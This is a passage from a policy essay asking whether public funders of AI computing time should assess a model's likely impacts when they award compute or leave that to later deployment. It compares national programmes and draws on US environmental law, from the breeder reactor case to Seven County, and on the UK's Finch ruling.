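The plan for NAIRR had been more ambitious. A federal task force published it in January 2023 as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, with a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. It recommended that NAIRR's operator work with an Ethics Advisory Board on ways to evaluate how proposed research and resources, such as datasets, would affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Users would also receive regular training on these subjects. The evaluations would have come close to an impact assessment at the point of allocation, but only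 for rights.

NSF appears to have adopted little of that part. The pilot used ordinary proposal review, and there is no clear sign of an ethics board that screens requests. The CREATE AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023 and again in 2025, would require NAIRR's operator to review applications and audit research for issues such as ethics, civil rights and safety. Congress had not passed it when NSF invited bids in 2025 for a permanent operations centre.

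NSF has since launched the centre, which will help it expand access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). A permanent operator would be well placed to do the screening the task force recommended, but it will have little reason to slow down applications unless NSF asks it to.

In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, partnerships of state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies that will widen access to compute. Each hub is another organisation between NSF and the researcher, so if NSF wanted applicants to describe risks, it would have to require the hubs to ask for this and decide whether to read the answers itself or leave that to the hubs.

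NSF reviewers judge all proposals on intellectual merit and "broader impacts". The second criterion concerns benefits to society, so an applicant can score well without mentioning any harm. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to bring ethical and societal considerations, including foreseeable risks, into its award process. In 2024, NSF asked the public how it should do so.

### Europe, the UK, Canada and India

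The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) runs the EU's AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for companies and researchers who develop AI. Its calls for companies have a quick route for small requests and a fuller review for requests above 50,000 hours on a GPU, the usual type of accelerator. The example grant's 8.64 million hours are about 173 times that amount. The review mainly covers the quality of the project and whether the team can use the machine well.

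Much of EuroHPC's money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which has a more developed ethics procedure. Applicants for a Horizon grant complete a self-assessment that includes questions about AI. Ethics experts can then examine a project that raises serious issues, and the funder can add the experts' requirements to the grant agreement. But an award of machine time is not in itself a Horizon grant, so a start-up does not automatically go through all these steps to get time on an AI Factory.

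UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, handles much of the access to the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers. UKRI's standard application form includes questions about ethics and responsible innovation, and applicants who see no such issues in their work must explain why. The experts who assess the science usually read the answer too.

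UKRI's question is the closest to an impact assessment among the general questions in these programmes, but it prescribes no method, and a paragraph may be enough to answer it. AIRR's faster routes for small awards tend to focus on technical readiness, so how much an applicant has to say about risk depends partly on the route.

Canada's conditions are the most detailed, but they apply to whoever builds the computing system. The government launched its AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program in April 2026 with up to $890 million over seven years for one large system, according to Mondaq (2026), which publishes legal briefings. Applicants must be non-profit organisations, universities, colleges, or consortia led by one of these. They must show that Canadians own the core infrastructure or control it by contract, and explain how they will prioritise keeping data in Canada. They must also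 submit three years of financial statements, plans for energy, cooling and security, and evidence of meaningful engagement with Indigenous peoples.

The ministry awards 40% of the score for alignment with five priorities:

- more computing capacity
- fast delivery
- room to expand later
- sovereignty and governance
- economic benefit

The list does not include the effects of the models that researchers will train. A separate National Service Layer will handle user support, and questions about individual projects would fit more naturally there. A university that uses the new machine to train a model for decisions about people would not have to complete Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The assessment would be required only if a federal department later used the model.

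Under the IndiaAI Mission, India's government approves private cloud companies and pays up to 40% of the cost when eligible start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent accelerators from them. Applicants mainly have to show that they are eligible and need the compute. If the government withdraws the subsidy, a user who can afford the full price may be able to keep renting the same chips from the same company, whereas withdrawing an allocation on a publicly owned supercomputer would end the project's access to that machine.

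### Checking use and withdrawing access

Supercomputing centres generally require users to accept an acceptable-use policy, and can suspend accounts that breach it. They record how many hours each project used, and sometimes which software it ran. These records help the centre catch users who mine cryptocurrency or share passwords. They are much less useful for determining what a model is for, because a training run for clinical summaries looks very similar to one for any other text.

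Funders often also require a final report, but it mostly covers publications and results. American agencies can suspend or terminate an award if the recipient breaks its terms, but as HUD discovered, that power depends on what the terms forbid. If the consortium trains the model it described within its allotted compute hours, it has met the usual conditions of a compute grant, whatever the hospitals later do with the summaries.

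## What is the case for reviewing compute when it is funded?

Much of the reasoning for requiring an assessment before funders award computing time appears in a dispute about nuclear reactors. In 1973, a US appeals court told the government to assess the environmental effects of a new type of reactor while it was still funding the research, about a decade before electricity companies were likely to use the reactor.

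### The breeder reactor case

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) dates from 1970. It requires US federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before they go ahead with major actions that would significantly affect the environment. Golub (1974), in *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs*, lists the five subjects that the original Act prescribed:

- the environmental impact of the proposed action
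- adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid
- alternatives
- how short-term uses of the environment relate to its long-term productivity
- resources that the agency would commit irreversibly

Congress has since amended the wording. An agency only has to study the harm and disclose it, so it can still go ahead with a damaging project once it has done this properly.

The case concerned the Atomic Energy Commission, which at the time both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commission's priority was the liquid metal fast breeder reactor. Ordinary reactors depend mainly on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder also turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors. A typical breeder was then expected to take about ten years to produce enough plutonium to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size.

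The court's opinion in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (Wright, 1973) puts the programme's federal funding at $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 and $130 million in fiscal 1972. The Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion in the years ahead. By 1980 the total would match federal spending on the development of all other energy sources combined, according to *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). President Nixon had promised a successful demonstration by 1980.

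The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued because the Commission had not prepared a statement on the programme as a whole. The Commission accepted that it had to assess each test facility and demonstration plant, and it had already done so for two of them. But it said the wider programme was still so remote and unformed that officials would have "to look into the crystal ball", and whatever they wrote would be meaningless. A district court agreed that no statement on the whole programme was due during research and development.

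The appeals court reversed that decision. Agencies already had to write statements when they licensed a private project or paid for a state highway, because such decisions allow other people to change the environment. Wright reasoned that developing the breeder had the same effect, since electricity companies could not build breeder plants until the technology existed. He also thought that investment in a technology "acts to compel" its use. And because research money is limited, how the government divided it would determine which sources of energy were available 10, 20 or 30 years later.

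Wright answered the crystal ball objection well by pointing out that the Commission had already forecast the programme's costs and benefits beyond the year 2000, and had used those forecasts to persuade Congress to pay for it. The forecasts left out environmental costs. He reasoned that the Commission knew enough about future reactors to estimate their waste too. The impact statement could be less exact than one for a highway, and the Commission could note in it which effects were still unknown.

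It was harder to decide when the statement was due. As the district judge had put it, nobody needs one at the stage of E = mc², and somebody must write one long before there are a thousand breeder plants. If an agency writes too early, it can only guess. If it waits until the technology has proved itself, the statement will be accurate but the important decisions will be over. Wright proposed four questions for striking a balance, and they can also be put to the example grant:

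| Question | The breeder in 1973 | The example grant |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon? | The Commission was confident and had a schedule up to 1980 | Success is fairly likely, since language models can already summarise text; the training takes 90 days |
| How much can anyone say now about the effects and the alternatives? | The Commission had estimates of the waste per plant and the number of plants | A lot about data, security and electricity; much less about use in hospitals |
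| What does the work commit for good, and which options does it close? | Over $100 million a year, with slower progress on rival designs | 8.64 million accelerator-hours, worth roughly $30 million, and the choice of training data |
| How serious would the effects be? | 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, hazardous for hundreds of years | Possible injury to patients, depending on how far doctors rely on the summaries |

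For the breeder, Wright found that all four answers favoured preparing a statement straight away. The answers for the grant are more mixed, because the ministry knows much more about some effects than about others. The ministry could justify assessing the training data early, but a detailed forecast of hospital use would be mostly guesswork.

Wright also wanted agencies with long research programmes to reconsider regularly, perhaps every year, whether it was time for a statement, and to give their reasons if they decided it was not. A compute funder could copy this part fairly easily. Even one page on why the ministry is not yet assessing a programme would give outsiders something to challenge.

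### What became of the breeder

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (1982) supplements the programme-wide statement that the Commission's successor issued in December 1975. By then the programme's forecasts already looked doubtful, and they turned out to be badly wrong. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, report that the Commission's 1974 draft projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2008. The actual figure was about 100. Golub reproduces a 1969 forecast that utilities would build 502 commercial breeders in the 1980s and 1990s, but they built none.

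Wright had called commercial use of the breeder "far from speculative". Seven years later, GAO's *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction* (1980) put the expected date at about 2020, compared with an earlier estimate of 1986. The Commission's lawyers had a point that the technology's future was hard to predict, though the Commission had supplied the bad forecasts. A sponsor asking for money has a strong incentive to predict success, and an assessment that relies on its predictions will overstate both the benefits and the amount of waste. A ministry that asks the consortium how many hospitals will adopt its model should expect a high number, and should also consider what would happen if none did.

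It isn't clear that the statement changed anything. Cochran and colleagues attribute the end of the breeder programme mainly to fears about nuclear proliferation and doubts that the reactors would be needed or economical. Golub quotes a critic who thought agencies under NEPA were merely giving better explanations of what they were already doing. The case is good evidence that someone can make a sensible argument for early review, but much weaker evidence that early review works.

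Its legal force is also limited. In Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts could not use a balancing test of this kind to require an environmental impact statement before an agency had made a proposal. *NEPA Off the Top* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976) doubted that the Court would have reversed the result for the breeder, which was an acknowledged programme. The Court narrowed the scope of NEPA reviews again in 2025 (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025).

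NEPA is also a law about the physical environment. Residents near Three Mile Island, where a reactor had an accident in 1979, argued that restarting the plant's other reactor would cause psychological harm and damage their communities. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that NEPA did not require the nuclear regulator to consider these harms, because an effect must have a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). NEPA may therefore require a federal agency to examine a new data centre's use of water and electricity, but it does not require anyone to examine whether a model trained there will give doctors wrong summaries or treat benefit claimants unfairly. The breeder case offers reasoning that can be applied to AI's social effects, but it creates no legal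 duty to review them.

### The same argument about compute

With compute in place of reactors, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer could not build the system without the public compute.
2. Once the public has paid for a model, there will be pressure to use it.
3. Some better alternatives are open only before the money is spent.
4. Reviews of single uses miss effects that build up across many uses.

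The conclusion is that the funder should have the likely effects examined before it makes the award.

If the system could not exist without the grant, the funder bears some responsibility for what the system does. But a responsible funder might still leave the review to the hospital, which will know far more. Pressure, lost alternatives and combined effects are reasons to think the hospital's review would come too late or cover too little. A review at the funding stage is needed only if at least one of these reasons holds.

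### Funding as a precondition

The government was paying for most of the breeder programme, which very likely would not have existed without it. Wright cites testimony to Congress that industry had committed about $25 million a year, less than a fifth of the federal funds for fiscal 1972.

A compute grant is rarely so decisive. If the ministry turns the consortium down, the consortium might rent the same chips with private money, adapt an open-weight model with far less compute, or give up. The grant was a precondition of the model only if the consortium would have given up without it. Even then, hospitals might buy a similar tool from another supplier, with similar risks to patients. Small awards matter even less. A doctoral student who receives 500 accelerator-hours could buy them for about $2,000 at the on-demand price used earlier, so an assessment might cost more than the award.

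However, a funder can't easily claim that its awards make no difference, because governments defend programmes such as NAIRR by arguing that researchers could not otherwise afford the compute. Either the awards make projects possible, or taxpayers are paying for something that would have happened anyway. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem when it told Congress that it could forecast the breeder's future but told the court that it could not.

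Often a project would have gone ahead without the award, but on a smaller scale or a year later. The funder is then responsible only for the difference. The ministry could ask applicants on the application form what they would do without the award. Applicants would have a reason to exaggerate their need, but those who did would be conceding that the result depended on the ministry's money.

Compute also has many more uses than a breeder reactor. A breeder plant produces electricity, plutonium and waste, so the Commission could multiply the waste from one plant by the expected number of plants. Nobody has a figure for harm per accelerator-hour. The same 4,000 accelerators could train a clinical language model or a weather model, and the two awards would look alike in the ministry's accounts.

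This is a serious problem for assessing compute in general, but less so for a named project, because the consortium has said what it wants to build and which data it will use. The assessment can cover the stated purpose and perhaps a few obvious alternatives, such as letting the model answer patients' questions. It will miss uses nobody has thought of yet. A hospital's assessment has the same weakness, but the hospital can revise it when staff start to use the model differently.

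### Money already spent

A model may look better after training than before because the cost of training can no longer be recovered. Let C be the cost of training the model, B the benefit of using it, and H the harm from using it. Before the compute is awarded, the project is worth funding only if B is greater than C + H. After training, the model is worth using if B is greater than H. If B is between H and C + H, the project is not worth funding, but the model would be worth using once trained.

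Suppose that training a model costs $30 million, and that the model will bring benefits of $25 million and cause $10 million of harm. The ministry should refuse to fund it, because the project would lose $15 million. But if the ministry pays anyway, the choice on day 91 is between using the model, for a net gain of $15 million, and discarding it, for no gain. Even an honest reviewer would then approve it. This is probably what Wright meant when he wrote that the balance shifts in favour of using a technology once the resources are committed.

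So an early review can prevent waste that a later review cannot. But the comparison does not show that an early review is needed to stop seriously harmful systems. If the harm were worth $40 million, the honest reviewer would also reject the model on day 91. Extending the argument from waste to serious harm requires assuming that the money already spent will bias the later reviewer.

Wright assumed something like this. He noted that government research creates vested interests, and that an agency with a legal duty to develop nuclear technology might play down its dangers. The Commission's environmental statement somewhat supports that suspicion. It presented the demonstration plant planned for Clinch River, Tennessee, partly as a way to build utilities' interest in the breeder, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

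The risk of bias depends on who decides whether to use the model. If a health ministry pays for the training and its own hospitals make that decision, the hospitals may well feel some pressure to make the investment look worthwhile. A county hospital that had no part in the grant has much less reason to care about the ministry's $30 million, and it can buy from another supplier.

The breeder's later history also counts against any strong version of the claim. Cochran and colleagues report that the government and its partners had spent about $1.7 billion on Clinch River by September 1983, and Congress still cut off the money the following month. The investment did not compel anyone to finish the plant, but it did make the project slow to stop. President Carter had suspended its licensing in 1977, yet Congress kept funding it for another six years while its managers ordered and stored the major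 components. The project's estimated cost eventually rose from $699 million to more than $4 billion.

The Fast Flux Test Facility, a reactor for testing breeder fuel, may be a closer parallel to public compute. The government finished building it in 1978 as part of the same programme. It lost its main purpose when Congress cancelled Clinch River, but it ran until 1992, and its supporters then tried to find it new work making medical isotopes or tritium for weapons. A government that has bought a supercomputer will also want to keep it in use. That pressure comes mostly from buying the machine, and a single 90-day award adds little to it. This favours a review while the ministry is designing the compute programme, before it has thousands of accelerators to keep in use.

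### Alternatives that close early

The Commission admitted that its commitment to one breeder design had slowed the development of others. Cochran and colleagues describe what happened to one rival, the molten-salt breeder, whose fuel circulates as a hot liquid. In 1972 Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked for $350 million over 11 years to develop it. The Commission refused, partly because it wanted fewer candidates and partly because the design would breed fuel more slowly. In January 1973 it told the laboratory to stop work on it, five months before the appeals court ruled that the Commission had to study alternatives.

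The Commission revived the work a year later but rejected a larger proposal. In 1976 the laboratory received a second order to stop, this time for budgetary reasons. The programme statement had come out the previous December, but it did not save the molten-salt alternative. Nobody can say whether that design would have turned out better.

Accelerators, however, can be used again. On day 91 the ministry can give the same 4,000 chips to a different project, so another applicant may have been delayed by three months but has not lost its chance for a generation. The argument that worked for long research programmes in nuclear engineering is therefore much weaker for a single compute allocation.

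Some choices are harder to reverse, most clearly the choice of training data. Before the run, the consortium can leave out notes that it has no permission to use. If it discovers the mistake afterwards, the only sure way to remove the notes' influence is to retrain the model without them. A full repeat would cost about another $30 million. The ministry can avoid this by asking a few questions about where the data come from, without having to forecast what hospitals will do.

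Other alternatives concern the programme as a whole. A ministry could fund many small specialised models instead of a few general ones, or spend part of the money on better medical records, which could make summaries less necessary. A committee that can only award machine time can't choose either option. If nobody examines these alternatives before the programme starts, later reviewers probably won't have the authority to do so.

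### Effects that no single hospital sees

According to federal guidance that Wright quotes, NEPA's programme-wide statements let officials examine cumulative effects that they might neglect case by case, and avoid reopening the same basic questions each time. A statement on one breeder plant could describe the waste from that plant, but it was less useful for deciding whether the country wanted to store 600,000 cubic feet of such waste.

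AI systems have cumulative effects too. Suppose that 200 hospitals adopt the consortium's model and each summarises 50,000 notes a year. The model leaves out a patient's drug allergy in one summary out of 25,000. Each hospital then has about two such cases a year and could easily attribute them to bad luck. Together, the 200 hospitals have 400 cases a year with the same cause. A hospital could follow every step of its own assessment without noticing this pattern.

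Sastry and colleagues also point out that some models could cause harm far beyond the place where someone uses them. If a model helps one user to design a dangerous pathogen, that user can share the design with anyone. The harm may then occur outside the setting that the deploying organisation described, even if its description was accurate. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for the most capable models to include rules on deployment, but argue that such rules would not be enough against the most severe risks.

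But the ministry can't see the 400 cases either. When it makes the award, it doesn't know how many hospitals will buy the model or how often the model will omit an allergy. Finding the pattern means collecting reports from many hospitals after deployment, and a health regulator could do that without the funder's help. The example shows that someone needs to look across uses, but that person need not work at the ministry or act before the award.

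Before deployment, a funder can better see what projects share. It can see, for example, that six of its grant holders plan to train on the same collection of notes, so a gap in that collection would affect all six models. It knows how much electricity the whole programme will use. It can also require every recipient to report serious errors to the same place. Cumulative effects are therefore a good reason to review the programme and its shared inputs, but a much weaker reason to require a long forecast from each applicant.

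### The funder's leverage

Nuclear power companies needed the government's permission to build a reactor, whoever paid for it. AI developers often need no such permission, which makes control over public compute more valuable. If the ministry objects to the consortium's plan, it can decline to award the hours. It does not have to show that the consortium would break a law, or trace copies of a finished model. Sastry and colleagues stress that it is much easier to keep people from using physical chips than from using data, algorithms or trained models.

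The ministry loses little by refusing an application, but the refusal may harm other people. If the model would have spared doctors thousands of hours of reading, patients lose that benefit, and the press won't report the loss because the system was never built. A committee can also use vague worries about risk to reject an applicant it dislikes. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards, and say that compute controls should apply only where the risk justifies acting in advance. For a grant programme, the safeguards would mean written reasons and some form of appeal. The ministry could also attach conditions instead of refusing.

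A large company can train a more capable model on its own chips without filling in the ministry's form, while the consortium, which may be more open and more cautious, has to wait. If the delay drives researchers to work for the company, the review could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce.

Governments can reply that they are answerable for their own spending even when they do not control anyone else's. The same objection would apply to almost any condition on a grant, including the rules that protect people in medical experiments. It still limits what the leverage argument can prove, because a review of public compute cannot replace rules for private developers, and a slow review may do harm if no such rules exist.

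### Few recipients

Reviewing compute may also be practical because it has few large users. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only tens of organisations were developing frontier AI, and that much of the relevant computing took place in a relatively small number of data centres. By contrast, thousands of offices might use a single model.

However, most recipients of public compute are not frontier developers, and a national programme may make hundreds of small awards. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised model can have harmful capabilities even if it needs little compute, so a reviewer who looks only at the biggest awards will miss some risks.

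Still, the size of the machine limits the number of large awards. A public computer with 4,000 accelerators can run at most four projects like the consortium's in a year, one after another. A small expert team could examine four proposals thoroughly. For the remaining awards, it could use a short set of questions to pick out projects on worrying subjects, such as virus design.

### Models that nobody can recall

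Once the consortium has published the model's parameters, neither it nor any single hospital can withdraw the model. Sastry and colleagues note that running a single copy takes relatively little compute, which makes it extremely hard to find out which computers are running it. Some hospitals would comply with a rule requiring every user to complete an assessment, but criminals and hostile states are unlikely to do so.

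That is a good reason to hold a review before publication, but publication comes well after the award. A review just before publication could use test results and would still come before the irreversible step. On this view, reviewers don't need to examine the risks of publication at the time of the award.

But the ministry has to secure its right to that later review in the terms of the award, while it can still withhold compute hours. Otherwise the consortium can publish the parameters on day 91 without submitting any test results.

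A model could also be stolen before a deployment review takes place. Sastry and colleagues warn that outsiders or employees could steal a model that its developer never meant to publish. The consortium has to protect the parameters as soon as they are worth stealing, which may be well before the run ends. The ministry can check those protections before it releases any machine time, without knowing anything about the hospitals that might use the model.

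## What is the case for waiting until deployment?

The ministry can check the consortium's security before training starts, but it cannot yet observe how doctors rely on the model's summaries. People who would leave the review to the hospital see this as a reason to wait. They argue that nobody can foresee a model's effects when the ministry awards the compute, and that a funder should answer only for what it controls. They also object that early review burdens a lot of harmless research, and that officials can use funding conditions for political ends. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, goes further and objects to assessing general-purpose models even at deployment.

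### Effects depend on the setting

The consortium's model could be harmless in one office and dangerous in another, depending on how much people rely on its summaries. Frazier and Reddie (2025) use cars as an analogy in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*. Experienced drivers taking heavy pickup trucks down a city street at 10 miles an hour are less dangerous than teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. They conclude that regulators should look mainly at what people use an AI system for and whether it suits that use.

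A committee awarding compute would have to guess at several such matters. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that the training works, a 50% chance that hospitals then buy the model, and a 40% chance that doctors then use it as the application describes. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14%, so about six times out of seven the committee would have assessed a use that never happened. These numbers are invented, but each additional uncertain step makes the predicted use less likely.

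The U.S. *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA) has contained a similar idea since Congress amended it in 2023. Under the act, an agency has a "proposal" only once it has a goal, is actively preparing to choose how to reach it, and can meaningfully evaluate the effects.

However, an assessment can say what would happen if a model were used in a certain way without predicting whether it will be. The committee can write that if doctors prescribe from the summaries, a missing allergy could injure a patient, so the consortium should measure how often its model leaves one out. That statement is equally sound whether the chance of adoption is 14% or 90%. A low chance is a reason to spend less effort on the question, but the consortium can still use the answer.

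Frazier and Reddie also give a reason to assess early. They describe a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, which may become unreliable on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower data, can only partly repair the mismatch. They therefore want developers to disclose their training data, and auditors to check the ratings given to models for particular uses. But if the mismatch is as hard to repair as they say, finding it when the consortium applies would save the most work, as with notes used without permission. The application already names both the data and the hospitals the consortium hopes to serve.

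Only the hospital can find out how much doctors will rely on the summaries. The argument from foresight is therefore a good reason to excuse grant applicants from forecasting hospital use in detail, but not from answering questions about the data.

### Answering for what one controls

The ministry does not choose the hospitals, write the doctors' instructions or run the model after the grant ends. If it had to answer for an injury three years later, the electricity company and the chip manufacturer might have to answer too, because the consortium could not have trained the model without them either. Responsibility has to stop somewhere, and the hospital seems the natural place, since it can require a doctor to check each summary and nobody earlier in the chain can. Also, if the ministry, the consortium and the hospital all assess the same danger, each may assume that one of the others has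 done it properly.

The comparison with the electricity company is a little unfair, though. An electricity company usually has to supply any customer who pays, while the ministry reads the applicants' plans and picks some of them. The ministry controls whether a project gets compute hours and on what terms, even though it cannot control how a doctor works.

"Answer for" can also mean either that a funder must pay for the injury or that it must only look into the possibility beforehand. It would be harsh to make the ministry pay for a mistake by a doctor it has never met. An impact assessment only requires the ministry to spend a day thinking about such mistakes, which is much less demanding.

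### How American law came to ask about control

Since the 1973 reactor case, the courts and Congress have mostly reduced how far ahead US environmental law requires agencies to look. The change began with *Metropolitan Edison Co. et al. v. People Against Nuclear Energy et al* (1983), which involved residents near Three Mile Island who feared the restart of a reactor. The U.S. Supreme Court traced a chain from the restart to the risk of an accident, then to the residents' perception of that risk, and finally to damage to their health. It decided that the chain was too long and compared its test to proximate cause, the rule that courts use in injury cases to decide which consequences of an act a person is responsible for.

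The Court also reasoned that if regulators had to study the psychological effects of risk, they would need to hire psychiatric experts and might have too little time and money left to protect the physical environment.

One of the Court's examples involved public money. If the federal health department set extremely strict requirements for hospitals that receive federal funds, some might close, and patients might die because they could not afford the hospitals that remained. NEPA would not require the department to assess those deaths, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment.

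Even so, the ruling supports waiting less than it may appear to. The residents' claim concerned harm from the fear of an accident. In a footnote, the Court called harm from an actual accident "an entirely different case", and noted that the nuclear regulator had already studied such accidents. A wrong summary that injures a patient is more like the accident than the fear of one. So the ruling doesn't suggest that reviewers should ignore a harm just because it is uncertain.

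Control became central in Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen (2004). The president had decided to let more Mexican trucks into the country, and a federal agency was writing safety rules for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that the agency did not have to study the environmental effects of the extra trucks because the decision to admit them was not the agency's. The Court reasoned that an agency is not the legally relevant cause of an effect it has no power to prevent.

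NEPA requires agencies to prepare a detailed statement for "major Federal actions", and in 2023 Congress amended the Act to limit these to actions subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. The amendment excludes non-federal projects with little or no federal funding. It also excludes loans, loan guarantees and other financial assistance if the agency does not exercise sufficient control over how the recipient uses the money or over the project's effects. The Act does not define how much control is sufficient, and the agency determines whether its own control is substantial.

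### A railway for crude oil

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still found it inadequate because the Board had not sufficiently considered the extra drilling in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

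The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Rieders Travis, *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*). He held that the Board had to assess the railway but not separate projects such as wells and refineries. He also told courts to defer substantially to agencies on what an impact statement should cover.

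The Board's lack of power was an important part of the reasoning. It did not regulate drilling, and federal law generally requires a railway to carry any lawful cargo, so the Board could not keep the oil off the trains. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) therefore reads the decision fairly narrowly. On that reading, agencies with wider powers, such as those that lease public land for drilling, may still have to consider the later effects of the projects they approve.

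A ministry that awards compute based on a research plan has wider powers than the Board, because it can reject the consortium over the model's intended use. India's compute subsidy is closer to the railway case, at least where officials mainly check that an applicant is eligible and needs the chips. Officials who cannot refuse an applicant over the intended use have less reason to study it.

In *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion*, published on Legal Planet, environmental law scholars Eric Biber and Dan Farber dispute the Court's view of causation. Ordinary injury law holds people responsible for some later acts by others. A landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a break-in, even though the burglar chose to commit it. Biber and Farber see no reason why an agency should not consider foreseeable decisions by others, especially since NEPA requires only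 a thorough review and imposes no liability on the agency.

They also note that an agency could avoid review by splitting a large project into smaller ones, such as the phases of a highway. The Court left some room to treat closely related projects as one, so judges will still have to decide where a project ends. A compute funder would have the same problem if the consortium applied separately for compute hours to train its model and to test it in hospitals.

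### Half the cost of a data centre

In July 2025, two months after the railway decision, President Trump issued an executive order titled *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order repeats that financial assistance is not a major federal action if the agency lacks substantial control over its use in the project. It tells agencies to presume that they lack such control whenever federal aid covers less than 50% of a project's total cost. The order also directs the commerce secretary to offer loans, grants and tax incentives to the projects it covers.

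These "qualifying projects" include data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load, according to the White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). They also include chip factories, power projects for data centres, and related projects that officials select. The consortium's 4,000 accelerators would draw less than 6 megawatts, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. A machine of that size would qualify only if an official selected it. The presumption also concerns building data centres, not awarding hours on a finished machine.

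The environmental consultancy ESA calculates that, under the presumption, the government could put $3.9 billion into an $8 billion project without triggering a NEPA review. The project might still need a review for another reason, such as a federal permit. ESA expects the permitting agency to take the lead in these cases, and worries that this agency may have a less complete view of the project than the funder had.

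The government's share of the cost is a poor measure of its control. A government that pays 10% of the bill can reserve the right to inspect the site, approve the tenants and recover its money after a breach, while one that pays 60% through tax relief may have none of these rights. The share is easy to calculate, which makes the rule predictable, but officials can avoid a 50% threshold by setting the share at 49%.

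A deeper problem with the control test is that a funder partly chooses how much control it has. An agency that writes strict terms gains control and perhaps a duty to assess the results, while one that writes loose terms can disclaim responsibility for them. When housing authorities used grant-funded cameras against tenants, HUD had no breach to act on because its terms did not forbid it. Under a pure control test, those loose terms would also have given HUD a reason not to look into that possibility beforehand.

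These limits set the minimum that a federal agency must assess. The American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL) notes that the railway decision does not stop an agency from assessing more. A compute funder could therefore still examine downstream uses if its own statute allows it to consider them.

### Oil and steel

European law also treats funding differently from construction. The EU's 2001 directive on strategic environmental assessment requires governments to assess many public plans and programmes before adopting them, but it excludes "financial or budget plans and programmes". In its guidance, the European Commission suggested that this exclusion could cover a plan for distributing grants or subsidies. It would probably also cover a ministry's formula for sharing out cloud credits. If the ministry also decided where to allow new data centres, it would find the exclusion harder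 to claim, because that plan would shape later decisions about particular buildings.

A separate EU directive covers individual construction projects. The UK kept its rules based on that directive after leaving the EU, and a decision under those rules supports the opposite conclusion from the American railway case. Surrey County Council had allowed an oil company to expand production at Horse Hill, a site in southern England, from two wells to six. The company's environmental statement included about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from the site itself, but left out the roughly 10 million tonnes that burning the oil would emit.

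In R (Finch) v Surrey County Council (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that permission for an oil project was unlawful because the council had not assessed the emissions from burning the oil. Everyone in the case agreed that somebody would refine and burn the oil. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, reasoned that the emissions were therefore effects of the project, even though they would occur far away and after other companies had handled the oil. He also rejected the claim that the emissions were outside the operator's control, since nobody could burn the oil if the operator left it in the ground. As in the US, the council's duty was only to assess the effects.

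Lord Sales, who dissented, thought such emissions were a matter for national policy and a county council was the wrong body to deal with them. He also thought the directive did not require local planners to assess the effects of later activities by other people. Much of the case for waiting relies on the same idea, that a question should go to the body with the knowledge and authority to act on the answer.

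Leggatt also said his reasoning would not extend to steel, which has many possible uses and whose effects depend on countless later decisions about what to make and how to use it. Someone assessing a steelworks could therefore reasonably leave those effects out. Compute is much closer to steel than to oil, because the committee that designs a national computing programme cannot trace an accelerator-hour to its final use.

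The consortium's project is somewhere in between. It has a stated purpose, but hospitals might not adopt it. Finch would support an early assessment only if later use was almost certain, such as when a welfare office had already ordered a model and needed public machine time to train it. It would give very little support to a long forecast of patient injuries from the consortium.

### Harmless research

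Most projects that receive public compute will never injure anyone. A team simulating ocean currents or searching for better battery materials may need many accelerator-hours, and a long questionnaire about affected groups would waste its time. Frazier and Reddie warn that strict rules for large training runs could hold back climate modelling, materials science and public health.

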